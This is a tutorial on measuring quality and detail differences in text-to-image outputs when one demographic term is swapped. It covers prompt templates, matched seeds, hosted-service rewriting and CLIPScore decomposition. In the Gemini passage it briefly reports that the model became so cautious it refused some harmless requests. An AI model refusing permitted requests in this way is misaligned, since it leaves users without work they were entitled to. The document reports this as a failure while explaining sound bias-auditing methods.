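# Measuring quality and detail differences in images generated for swapped demographic terms

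## What is compared when one demographic term is swapped

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Imagen generate pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Researchers who test these models for social bias have mostly used prompts that name no group, such as "a photo of a doctor", and counted how often each group appears. A different test uses prompts that do name a group and checks whether the pictures come out equally well whichever group is named.

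The test uses two swapped prompts, which are identical except for a demographic term, meaning a word or phrase that names an ethnicity, gender, age or disability. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*. They asked DALL-E for "a blond woman leading a meeting" and got a blond white woman leading a meeting. When they asked for a "disabled woman leading a meeting", the picture showed a visibly disabled person attending the meeting but not leading it. The example illustrates a difference but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The pair is also looser than a proper test would need, because "blond" is a hair colour and not a demographic term.

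Two images generated from prompts that differ in one demographic term can be compared in four ways. Term adherence is whether an image shows the demographic attribute in its prompt. Prompt alignment is how far it shows everything in the prompt, including both the person and the scene. Here the model drew the requested person but did not show them leading the meeting, as the prompt asked. Rendering fidelity is how realistic an image is and how free it is of artifacts (visible defects such as a malformed hand or a smeared face), whatever it depicts. The images can also differ in details that neither prompt mentioned, such as the furniture, the clothes or the light.

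A single image can do well on some measures and poorly on others. If the prompt asks for a disabled woman leading a meeting, a sharp photograph of a disabled woman taking notes at the back of the room has perfect term adherence and excellent fidelity, but it doesn't show her leading the meeting. A single overall quality score would hide this failure.

### Quality disparity and representation bias

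A quality disparity is a systematic difference in how well a model generates images of different groups when the prompt names the group. Representation bias is a skew in how often different groups appear when the prompt doesn't name one. People call both "bias", which causes a lot of confusion.

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, kept them apart in a benchmark of 26 models. Under "bias" they measured the gender and skin tone of the people in the images. Under "fairness" they measured how much alignment changed when they altered the gender in a caption or rewrote the caption in African American dialect. Around half of the models lost human-rated alignment under these changes. (The dialect test alters how the user writes and leaves alone who should be in the picture, so only the gender test is a swap of a demographic term.)

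*LightFair* (2025), a paper on debiasing Stable Diffusion, has the same distinction as two equations. Write c for the subject of the prompt, say "doctor", and a for an attribute such as "female". Equalized odds is the condition

P(aᵢ | prompt(·, c)) = P(aⱼ | prompt(·, c))

where the dot marks an attribute left blank. A prompt for "a doctor" should then yield each group equally often. Equalized quality is the condition

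Q(prompt(aᵢ, c)) = Q(prompt(aⱼ, c))

where Q is a quality score for images of a group that the prompt does name. Nothing in the algebra makes one condition follow from the other, and in actual models they come apart.

FinetuneFD retrains Stable Diffusion to show groups more evenly. In the LightFair comparison, it reduced the gender skew on neutral prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.5. But the quality gap between images for prompts that specify men and prompts that specify women rose from 1.90 to 2.31, on a scale based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. The reported spreads were 0.67 and 0.35, so the increase is only suggestive and could be noise. The method's quality gap by race fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.41.

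Google's Gemini app had a version of this problem in February 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when asked for, say, football players. The tuning failed to account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong, and the model also became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get what they asked for. He did not report which groups fared worse, so the episode can't be used to measure any gap, but it shows that tuning for neutral prompts can coincide with failures on specific ones.

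Stable Diffusion v2.1 looks like the reverse case. Its gender skew on neutral job prompts in the LightFair tests was high, at 0.85 (lower is more even), against 0.73 for v1.5. But Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, had people rate faces from v2.1 and found no significant difference in quality between demographic groups (p = 0.498). Their prompts used celebrity names instead of demographic terms, and failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. On LightFair's CLIP-based measure, the same model has a quality gap of 1.84 between men and women. Whether it has a quality disparity therefore depends on who or what scores the images.

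Models that favour one gender for a job often also produce lower-quality images of the other. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared generated images with web search results for prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". With a few exceptions, the images looked more like real photographs when the prompt named the gender that the model already favoured for that job. Adding "male" to "nurse" therefore mostly produces images of men, but they may be less realistic. Naik and Nushi suspect that lack of variety explains part of the difference, since DALL-E 2's images for "female announcer" were mostly of East Asian women.

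Much recent work uses neutral prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) covers six open-weight models and five hospital jobs. Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL produced mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev produced mostly women in most roles. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), the share of people who looked white rose slightly from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These results don't show whether FLUX.1-dev will produce a good image when a user asks for "a male nurse". Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to measuring quality in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They compared the racial mix of images with census figures, and separately measured how alike the images within each racial group were. The second measure matters because a model could match the census exactly and still give every member of one group nearly the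 same face.

### Expected and unrequested differences

Two images generated from swapped prompts should differ in the ways the prompts do. Changing "white" to "Black" should change skin tone and hair, changing "young" to "elderly" should add wrinkles, and an image of "a woman in a wheelchair" should show a wheelchair and a seated pose. A measure that penalised these differences would penalise the model for following the prompt.

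Unrequested differences are changes in things the term does not mention, such as clothing, setting or sharpness. Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for images of a man with his car, changing only the man's nationality. The cars were shiny and new for American men but broken down for Iraqi and Ethiopian men.

The effect persists in newer models. For *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 8,000 images of everyday objects with five models, including GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro, using prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people". Cars "for men" were mostly sedans, and cars "for women" were compacts or hatchbacks. In 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group, all 20 images shared the same value of some attribute, as with rose gold laptops for women. The images contain no people, and the term describes an intended customer,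 so the study is evidence that a demographic term can change the details around a person, but it doesn't measure how well the models draw the person.

It also shows why deciding whether a difference is expected or unrequested is partly a value judgment. Someone who types "car for women" may well want a different car. Choi and colleagues accept that differences between groups are not a problem in themselves, since real preferences may differ. They object to exaggerated differences, especially when every image for a group shows the same option.

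*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a strict editing procedure that changes the race and gender of a person in a photograph and keeps everything else the same: background, objects, camera angle, pose, clothing, expression, approximate age and photographic style. This rule works for faces but doesn't work for a wheelchair user, whose pose has to change. It is debatable for a prompt about a Nigerian bride, where one viewer will see traditional dress as accurate and another as a stereotype. It is much easier to agree that sharpness should stay the same, because hardly anybody would defend blurrier pictures of one group. Mucher and colleagues point out that what counts as an unbiased model is a normative question, which they decline to answer. An auditor still has to decide whether clothing should stay the same when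 the term is swapped, and it is better to decide before seeing the images.

### Seeds, embeddings and classifiers

Of the 26 models that Lee and colleagues tested, 21 are diffusion models. (The rest include autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece.) Training a diffusion model begins with a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε over many steps:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

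The number ᾱₜ falls towards zero as the step t rises, so noise gradually replaces the picture. A neural network learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. An encoded version of the prompt guides each prediction.

The random seed is the number that sets the starting noise. The same seed, prompt and settings normally reproduce the same picture, while changing only the seed gives a different one. With matched seeds, every version of a swapped prompt starts from the same noise, which removes one accidental reason for the images to differ. According to LightFair, the broad subject of an image ("a doctor") takes shape early in the process, while gender cues such as hair and facial features appear later. So with matched seeds, much of the layout may stay the same when the term changes, but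 this isn't guaranteed.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, with similar items getting similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96.

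CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, embeds images and texts in one shared space. It learned from images paired with captions, so the embedding of a dog picture should be close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". This makes CLIP convenient for scoring how well an image matches its prompt. But many versions of Stable Diffusion also use CLIP to encode the prompt. If CLIP embeds a group's name poorly, both the picture and its score can be wrong, and the error may not be visible in the score. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that CLIP's embeddings carry biases from internet data and that it handles uncommon phrases badly.

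A classifier is a model that assigns labels, such as "female" or "over 60". It can miss an attribute that is there (a false negative) or report one that isn't (a false positive). Naik and Nushi ran the face classifier FairFace on images generated from their gendered prompts, and it labelled 60% of Stable Diffusion's images for "a male administrative assistant" as female. The generator presumably failed to follow the word "male" in some of these images, and the classifier may have mislabelled others. Without the classifier's error rates, we can't tell how much each contributed to the 60%.

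An average error rate also doesn't show whether a classifier makes more errors on one group than on another. Choi and colleagues checked their automatic labels against a human's and found agreement on 960 of 1,040, a respectable 92.3%. But suppose that a model draws a stethoscope in every image of a doctor, and that the classifier detects it in 95% of images of one group and 85% of images of another. The scores would differ by ten points even though the stethoscope was in every image. This is measurement bias, a gap in scores that comes from the measuring model rather than the images.

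### Uneven training data as a possible cause

A model may make worse pictures of one group because its training data, which comes largely from the internet, contains more images of some groups than of others. Rosenberg and colleagues explored this explanation using a Gaussian mixture model.

Suppose that there are two groups, a and b, and that images of each group follow a bell curve in many dimensions (a Gaussian) with its own mean and its own pattern of variation. Call these Dₐ and D_b. In the world, a fraction α of images show group a. In the training data the fraction is β. Then

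world: D = αDₐ + (1 − α)D_b

training data: D_S = βDₐ + (1 − β)D_b

The model learns an estimate D̂_S from a finite training set. Rosenberg and colleagues measure its distance from the true D by total variation: the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. They prove that with enough training images, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

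TV(D̂_S, D) > (|α − β| / 2) · H²(Dₐ, D_b)

Here H² is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure from 0 to 1 of how different the two groups' images are.

The proof is short. The training mix sits at distance |α − β| · TV(Dₐ, D_b) from the true mix, which is at least |α − β| · H². A known result on learning mixtures puts the learned distribution within any chosen distance of the training mix, given enough samples. Choose half of |α − β| · H² for that distance, and by the triangle inequality the other half must remain between the learned distribution and the truth. (The sample size in the proposition grows with the square of the image's dimension and treats |α − β| as a constant. Following the substitution through, a smaller mismatch needs many more images.)

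If the groups are equally common in the world (α = 0.5), group a makes up 80% of the training data (β = 0.8), and H² is 0.5, the floor is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Collecting more images from the same skewed source will not get the model below this floor, but the floor is zero if α equals β.

The bound applies only to the overall mix of images. A model with plenty of data could learn both bell curves almost perfectly and get only the proportions wrong, in which case it would still do well when asked for group b alone. The proposition is therefore strictly about representation bias. Uneven data can also produce a quality disparity through ordinary sampling error. If 9,000 of 10,000 training images show group a, the estimate of group b's mean comes from only 1,000 images. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it will be about three times as large for group b as for group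 a if the two groups vary equally.

The mixture is an idealisation, which Rosenberg and colleagues call a tractable proxy for gaining intuition. Real images do not form two bell curves, and a real model can learn to render hands and lighting from one group's pictures and apply this to another's. They tested the argument empirically with StyleGAN, an older kind of face generator, trained on a celebrity dataset that is over 58% female. Its best faces were mostly female and its worst mostly male, consistent with the argument. But StyleGAN takes no text prompt, and the nearest-neighbour method used to sort the faces may favour the group with more real examples nearby. Uneven data is a plausible cause of quality disparity, but the mixture model doesn't prove that it is the cause in any particular generator.

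### The order of work

An audit begins with the prompts and matched seeds, because a badly built pair makes every later measurement unreliable. Alignment scores then give a quick first estimate of how well each group's images fit their prompts. The auditor uses attribute detectors (classifiers, or models that answer questions about a picture) to check whether the named person appeared and which other details changed, and fidelity measures to assess realism, sharpness and artifacts. People rate at least a sample of the same images. The auditor then tests the measuring models for demographic bias before estimating the gap between groups and its uncertainty.

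## Writing the prompts and generating matched images

### Scenes

A scene template is a sentence with a gap for the demographic term, such as "a photo of a garage where {term} is repairing a bicycle". The template needs to include things that somebody can check in the picture, such as the garage, the bicycle and the repair. The template "a photo of {term}" specifies little besides the person, so the images reveal little about prompt alignment.

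An audit needs many templates, because a difference can be large in one scene and small in another. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday things. Traditional clothing appeared in 45% of the images of couples cooking but in only 12% of the images of someone working from home on a laptop. An auditor who tried only one of these scenes would get a misleading idea of how common it is. (The templates differed in more than the activity. The laptop prompt asked for one person in profile and the others asked for couples or groups, which gives more chances for somebody to be in traditional dress.)

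Every scene should also be possible for every term. "Climbing a ladder" is a reasonable request for an elderly woman but not for most wheelchair users, so a low score for that prompt would reflect the auditor's choice of scene.

Captions that people wrote for real photographs cover a wider range of scenes than an auditor is likely to invent. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) built almost 73,000 prompt triplets, nearly all from four caption datasets. Each caption triplet has a neutral version with "person" or "people", a feminine one with "woman" or "women", and a masculine one with "man" or "men". The other 811 triplets use sentences ChatGPT wrote about professions, with "female" or "male" added before the profession. The researchers generated images from all the prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1.

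In *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, the later journal version, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) explain that they chose only captions that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human. "The person and a boy are playing badminton" fails because the boy would put a male figure into all three versions. Swapping terms automatically can also introduce grammatical errors, such as "an female ecologist" in the paper's sample feminine prompt. Nobody knows whether an error like this affects the image, but it is easy to fix, and if it occurred with only some of the terms, it would be another difference between the groups.

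Wu and colleagues then ran an object detector over the images. In most of the datasets, the objects named in the prompt did not differ significantly by gender. The objects that the model added to the scene did. With Stable Diffusion 2.0 and captions from the Flickr30k dataset, 69% of the children detected in the feminine and masculine images were in the feminine ones, and 91% of the baseball teams were in the masculine ones. These proportions are more informative than the p-values (all below 0.00001 for the full sets of objects), since with tens of thousands of images even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The proportions also depend on a detector that sometimes missed women and streets that human checkers could see.

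Unrequested differences probably appear less often when a prompt names the objects in a scene than when it leaves the setting open, so a good set of templates includes both kinds of prompt.

### Terms and baselines

The prompt "a person" is not a neutral baseline for gender, because the model still has to draw a particular person. Wu and colleagues found that the images from neutral prompts looked more like the masculine images than the feminine ones in every dataset and with every version of Stable Diffusion they tested. The gap was small. With version 1.4 and captions from the Conceptual Captions dataset, the average CLIP similarity to the neutral image was 0.808 for the masculine version and 0.794 for the feminine one. Many auditors will want to measure how far each group falls short of the "a person" baseline, but counting that distance as a fault would penalize images of women even when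 nothing was wrong with them.

Comparing the groups directly is better, but "a person" is still useful for testing whether naming any group at all makes the images worse.

A similar problem arises with terms that name a single attribute, such as "a Black person", because they leave gender unspecified. If the model draws men in 80% of its images of "a Black person" and 50% of its images of "a white person", the comparison mixes ethnicity with gender, and representation bias affects the test of quality. Using "a Black woman" and "a white woman" avoids this but requires more terms. Four ethnicities, two genders, three ages and the presence or absence of a disability already make 48 combinations.

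A model is also likely to have seen the fewest examples of combined attributes. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, trained generators on 62,094 chest X-rays. The rarest combinations of age, sex and race had between 47 and 92 images each. A training set could include many Asian patients, many women and many people over 80, but very few Asian women over 80. An audit that tests each attribute separately would miss any effect of this shortage on the generated images.

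Age and disability terms need the most careful wording because English has so many of them. "Old", "elderly", "senior" and "75-year-old" are not interchangeable. A number gives raters a specific age to judge against, while "elderly" is closer to what users type. Terms for adults should be unambiguous, so "young woman" is better than "girl". Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models tended to produce sexualised images for prompts with "a [age] year old girl".

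The prompt "a disabled woman" leaves the disability to the model. "A deaf woman" names one, but deafness is often invisible, so a good image may not show it. "A woman who uses a wheelchair" is specific and visible, which makes it the easiest to score, though it can't represent disability in general. People also disagree about whether "disabled person" or "person with a disability" is better, so an audit should test at least two wordings. If scores differ as much between "disabled woman" and "woman with a disability" as between "disabled woman" and "woman", the audit has mostly measured the effect of phrasing.

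### Longer and rarer phrases

Some groups have one-word names and others need a phrase. Changing "a young woman" to "a woman who uses a wheelchair" changes who is in the picture, but it also lengthens the prompt, adds an object for the model to draw, and uses a phrase that is probably much rarer in training captions. If the wheelchair images come out worse, any of these changes could be the reason.

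Extra words in a prompt may make the images worse even when they describe nothing visible. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) added clauses such as "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender" to short prompts. They generated nine images per prompt, and people counted how many showed a recognisable person and fitted the description. For Stable Diffusion, the average count across two professions fell from 8.5 to 3, while the count for prompts about clothes and makeup fell only from 7.3 to 6.3. Two professions and a model from 2022 are weak evidence, and the raters may simply have found the longer description harder to satisfy. But a drop as large as the one for professions would obscure most of the gaps that an auditor hopes to detect.

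Ibrahim and colleagues measured how far demographic words move a text's embedding in the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They took 36,562 chest X-ray summaries written by radiologists and made 24 versions of each, one for every combination of three ages, two sexes and four races, by adding a demographic prefix. They then compared the embedding of each version with that of the plain text. The embedding moved 2.8 times as far in the shortest quarter of the summaries (1 to 11 words) as in the longest quarter (29 to 59 words). The shift was roughly proportional to the length of the text raised to the power −0.67, so the embedding of a text four times as long moved about 40% as far.

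Everyday prompts are short. "A photo of a doctor" has five words, and if the same pattern held, adding a demographic phrase would shift its embedding about two and a half times as far as it would shift the embedding of a 20-word prompt. Gaps between groups might then be larger for short prompts. In that case, an audit that used only long, detailed prompts would underestimate the gaps ordinary users see.

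The figures may not apply to everyday prompts. CLIP learned from web captions, where "woman" is far more common than "bibasilar atelectasis", so it may well handle ordinary sentences differently from medical ones. The prefixes also took up seven tokens (words or pieces of words) whichever group they named, whereas many everyday terms are a single word. Nor is a shift in the embedding damage in itself, since the model would draw the same person every time if the embedding didn't change.

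It is also unclear how much the size of the shift in the text embedding affects the image. When Wu and colleagues changed "person" to "woman", the embeddings before and after the change had a cosine similarity of 0.909 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.980 in version 2.0, which has a different text encoder. The shift was over four times as large in the older model (0.091 against 0.020), though cosines from two different encoders aren't strictly comparable. Yet the images changed by almost the same amount, with CLIP similarities of 0.794 and 0.797. Many newer generators use other text encoders.

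Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence that demographic wording is linked to image quality. A generator trained with demographic words in the prompts produced images further from real X-rays than one trained without them (94.5 against 70.9 on FID, a distance between sets of images, where lower is better). Without those words, though, the generator produced the requested sex no more often than chance. Hardly any prompts exceeded the encoder's limit of 77 tokens, so lost text doesn't explain the difference in quality. But every patient's prompt began with the demographic words, so the result doesn't show that quality fell more for one group than another.

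An auditor can control for length when writing the prompts. The terms being compared should have about the same number of words, and the set should include both short and long templates to show whether the gap between terms changes with length. When naming a group takes a phrase, a control phrase with the same structure helps. "A woman who carries a backpack" is as long as "a woman who uses a wheelchair" and also adds an object, so if both sets of images are equally bad, the wheelchair isn't the cause. Matching terms by how rare they are in the training captions is harder, since few auditors can search those captions.

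### Names as stand-ins

Rosenberg and colleagues used names instead of explicit demographic terms. They needed many different people for each group, but prompts such as "an Indian man" produced faces that "look quite similar" from one image to the next. They asked GPT-3.5 for 20 ordinary names and 30 celebrity names for each of eight combinations of sex and ethnicity, then used five fixed seeds per name to generate several pictures of what was meant to be the same person.

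Names produced more varied faces and are closer to how people write about individuals. But a name can also suggest a generation, religion, country or social class, and a celebrity's name may steer the model toward particular photographs in its training data. GPT-3.5 chose the lists, so they reflect the names it generates as typical of each group. If the images for one list are worse, the cause could be ethnicity or that its names are less common online. Names can't indicate most disabilities, and they indicate age only roughly.

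An image of a white woman is plainly a failure of term adherence when the prompt says "a Black woman", but it may not be a failure when the prompt uses a name that many Black women have. Rosenberg and colleagues checked by hand that the faces belonged to the intended groups, which suited their purpose of building a dataset. An auditor measuring quality should instead record the result of such a check as a measurement and keep the images that fail.

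I expect the near-identical faces to matter too, because a user who asks for ten Indian men and gets nearly the same face ten times has been badly served. Replacing the terms with names would hide this problem, so explicit terms are better for the main test, with names tested separately.

### What matched seeds hold fixed

To start matched images from the same noise, the auditor must reuse the seed number and also fix the image size, the software version and preferably the hardware, because the same seed can produce different noise when those other settings change. The number of denoising steps, the denoising procedure and the guidance scale (how strongly the prompt steers the image) should also stay the same.

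The benefit is statistical. Let A and B be the quality scores of two images from a swapped pair, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the shared noise makes some layouts easier to draw well for both groups, the correlation ρ is positive and the difference between the groups has lower variance. At ρ = 0.5 the variance halves, the same reduction as doubling the number of images would give. At ρ = 0, matching doesn't change the variance.

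How much of the picture survives a swap? Wu and colleagues used the same seed within each triplet and compared the images with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are in local brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average was 0.516 between neutral and feminine images and 0.543 between neutral and masculine ones. A single changed word had therefore altered much of the picture. (To find out what the seed contributed, an auditor can calculate the same score for pairs of images with different seeds.)

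If a chair disappears from a matched pair when "man" becomes "woman", the cause could be gender or chance in that seed, and only a pattern over many seeds can tell them apart. Wu and colleagues tested this by using 1,000 seeds with one caption about a person looking at falling balloons, which gave 3,000 images. The mix of objects in the neutral images was again closer to the masculine images (0.773) than to the feminine ones (0.733). Chance in the seeds is unlikely to explain that difference, but the test covers only one scene. For the 51,219 triplets from the COCO dataset, they used a single seed each, which gives weaker evidence about any particular scene but makes the overall result more likely to hold elsewhere.

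The auditor should choose the seeds before generating any images and keep the poor-quality results. Any change to the prompt must apply to every group. Rosenberg and colleagues found that "a photo of the face of {identity}" worked well in one model but produced poor faces in Stable Diffusion 2.1, so they added heavily weighted instructions such as "realistic" for that model. Groups can still be compared fairly within each model, but the two models no longer had the same prompts.

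### Hosted systems

OpenAI, Google and other companies offer image generators as online services, some of which rewrite the user's prompt before passing it to the model. Alsudais collected the rewritten prompts that OpenAI's API (its interface for programmers) returned with each DALL-E 3 image. They averaged nearly four sentences. When he asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the rewritten prompt described them "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and making "a traditional Saudi dish" in a kitchen with geometric patterns. Other rewritten prompts added genders, ages and words such as "Caucasian" and "Hispanic".

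This rewriting undoes the matching of prompts, because the versions that reach the model may differ in length, clothing and setting as well as in the demographic term. It may also explain some of the unrequested differences between images. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for images with traditional clothing, compared with 16.6% of the others. However, this comparison pools all five activities, and the word appeared in 88% of the cooking prompts but 1% of the laptop prompts, so part of the gap comes from the activity shown. The word also sometimes describes the food.

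Gemini's API returned no rewritten prompts, yet traditional clothing appeared in 26% of its images, not far below the 31% for DALL-E 3. Either the service rewrites prompts without telling the user or the model adds the clothing by itself, and an outside auditor cannot tell which. An audit of a hosted service measures the behaviour of the whole system, and it is fair to judge alignment against the prompt the user typed.

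Refusals and filtered images create a different problem, missing data. OpenAI's API raised a safety flag whenever a prompt contained "South Sudan", and Alsudais could not obtain images for Sudan or Myanmar either. He dropped all three, reducing his list from 209 countries to 206. His dataset was then complete, but it excluded the countries whose people the service had failed to draw.

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests for each of two groups, and the service returns 980 images of one group and 800 of the other, refusing the remaining requests. If 90% of the returned images in each group are acceptable, comparing only those images shows no gap. But 88.2% of the requests for the first group led to an acceptable image, compared with 72% for the second. The auditor should report both comparisons. The refusals may also cluster in certain scenes, such as beaches or hospitals, so the auditor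 should compare image quality only on scenes where both groups have images.

A company can also change its model without announcing it. If all the images of men come from Monday and all the images of women from Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like a gender gap. Sending the requests in random order prevents this, and repeating a few fixed prompts at the start and end of the audit may reveal a change. Many services don't let users set the seed, so the images can't be matched and the audit needs more of them.

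For each request, the auditor should log:

- the exact prompt and any rewritten version that came back
- the model name and version, the date and time, the seed and all settings
- refusals, filter warnings and error messages, with the number of retries

### An illustrative audit

The worked examples in later sections use the following invented design. An auditor tests an open-weight model that accepts seeds, using 50 scene templates (half short and half long), 6 demographic terms and 20 seeds. Each term gets 50 × 20 = 1,000 images, for a total of 6,000.

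The six terms are "a young man", "a young woman", "an elderly woman", "a white woman", "a Black woman" and "a woman who uses a wheelchair". Each comparison changes one attribute and keeps the number of words the same. In addition to the 6,000 images, the auditor generates three control sets of 1,000 images each.

| Purpose | Images to compare |
|---|---|
| Gender | "a young man" and "a young woman" |
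| Age | "a young woman" and "an elderly woman" |
| Ethnicity | "a white woman" and "a Black woman" |
| Disability | "a woman who uses a wheelchair" and "a woman who carries a backpack" (control) |
| Paraphrase | "a young woman" in the original templates and in reworded ones (control) |
| Irrelevant adjective | "a young woman" and "a punctual young woman" (control) |

The paraphrase and the irrelevant adjective are control swaps. They measure the noise floor, the size of the gap that appears when nothing relevant to demographics has changed. This gap is not necessarily zero. Bansal and colleagues scored how unevenly men and women appeared in images of various professions, from 0 for equal numbers to 1 for a single gender. DALL-E mini, a small open model, scored 0.90 on the plain prompts. Adding a clause about all individuals being able to do the job "irrespective of their gender" lowered the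 score to 0.80. Adding the unrelated clause "if compassion is the basis of morality" instead lowered it to 0.71.

Those prompts named no group, so the scores measure who appeared in the images, not image quality. CLIP assigned the genders and agreed with human annotators only 78% to 85% of the time, so some of the change in the scores may come from labelling errors. The illustrative audit runs the control images through the same measuring models as all the others, so the noise floor includes such errors.

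## Scoring how well each image matches its prompt

The auditor needs to score how well each generated image matches its prompt. CLIPScore is the usual first choice because it is fast and needs no reference photograph. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the metric to rate captions of existing photographs. Researchers who test image generators use it to rate the picture instead, treating the prompt as its caption.

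### Computing a CLIPScore

If c is the CLIP embedding of the text and v is the CLIP embedding of the image, then

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The formula sets negative cosines to zero, though Hessel and colleagues never observed one. Their cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4, and they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1. The theoretical maximum is 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025), but ordinary images score far below it.

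The version of CLIP they used produces embeddings of 512 numbers each, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the image embedding is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the text embedding is (4, 2, −2, −1). The products of the matching entries add up to 4 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 3, and the embeddings have lengths 2 and 5. The cosine is therefore 3 / (2 × 5) = 0.30, and the CLIPScore is 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75.

Papers report this result as the raw cosine (0.30), the CLIPScore (0.75), or the cosine times 100 (30). A gap of 2 points on the last scale is only 0.05 in CLIPScore, so an auditor should say which scale they used. The score also depends on the version of CLIP and any standard phrase added to the text. Hessel and colleagues recommend putting "A photo depicts" before every caption.

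CLIPScore is imprecise for single images. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and a caption in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their version of CLIP also processes images at only 224 by 224 pixels, so a malformed finger will often be too small to affect the score.

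The same score can also mean different things for different styles of picture. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a score of 0.3 is fairly low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. If a generator produces illustrations more often for "an elderly woman" than for "a young woman", the average scores could differ even if every image matched its prompt exactly.

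### When the text changes too

Swapping the demographic term in a prompt changes both the images and the text that CLIPScore compares them with. CLIP may place one phrase closer to photographs in general than another, perhaps because the phrase is more common in web captions. Every image for the closer phrase would then get a higher score, regardless of its quality.

The invented audit uses the template "a photo of a garage where {term} is repairing a bicycle". Suppose that images of "a young woman" have an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with their prompt, and images of "an elderly woman" average 0.27 with theirs. The corresponding CLIPScores are 0.75 and 0.675, a difference that looks like a quality disparity.

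The auditor then scores the same images against a shared text without the demographic term, "a photo of a garage where someone is repairing a bicycle". Both sets now average 0.28. By CLIP's measure, both sets show the garage, the bicycle and the repair equally well, and the gap appears only when the text includes the demographic term.

The shared text isn't perfectly neutral. Wu and colleagues found that images for "person" look more like images of men, so CLIP may also link "someone" more closely to some groups than to others. A text that mentions no one, such as "a photo of a garage with a half-repaired bicycle", avoids this problem but no longer tests whether the person is doing the repair. Scoring the images against both texts takes very little extra compute.

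Equal scores on the shared text don't prove that the images are equally good. CLIP may give "an elderly woman" a low score whatever the picture shows, or the generator may often have drawn a younger woman, in which case the full prompt does fit the images less well.

### Scoring every image against every text

A fuller design scores each image against every version of its prompt. In the invented example, the average cosines might be:

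| Images generated for | Text: "a young woman" | Text: "an elderly woman" | Shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a young woman" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| "an elderly woman" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Write S(i, j) for the average cosine between the images for term i and the text that names term j, with y for the young woman and e for the elderly woman. The original gap, S(y, y) − S(e, e), is exactly the sum of two parts:

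image part = ½ [S(y, y) − S(e, y) + S(y, e) − S(e, e)]

text part = ½ [S(y, y) − S(y, e) + S(e, y) − S(e, e)]

The image part compares the two sets of images using the same text, and here it is ½ (0.02 − 0.02) = 0. The text part compares the two texts using the same images, and it is ½ (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.03, which is the whole gap.

A faulty generator can produce the same split, so the split alone doesn't show that the images are fine and CLIP is to blame. Suppose CLIP treats both phrases equally, so that an image scores 0.30 with the phrase that describes it and 0.26 with the other, but three quarters of the images for "an elderly woman" show a young woman. The full set for that prompt then averages 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.26 = 0.27 with its own prompt and 0.29 with the other. The image part is again 0 and the text part is again 0.03.

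To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to know who is in the pictures. If people check the images and the auditor keeps only those that show an elderly woman, the gap disappears when the generator was at fault, because the remaining images score 0.30. If CLIP simply gives the phrase lower scores, the gap stays. (The images that failed the check still count as failures of term adherence. The auditor sets them aside only for this diagnosis.)

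A nonzero image part is easier to interpret. If the images of elderly women scored lower on all three texts, the most likely reasons would be that they show the scene less clearly or differ in style, though CLIP may also give lower scores to scenes that include elderly people.

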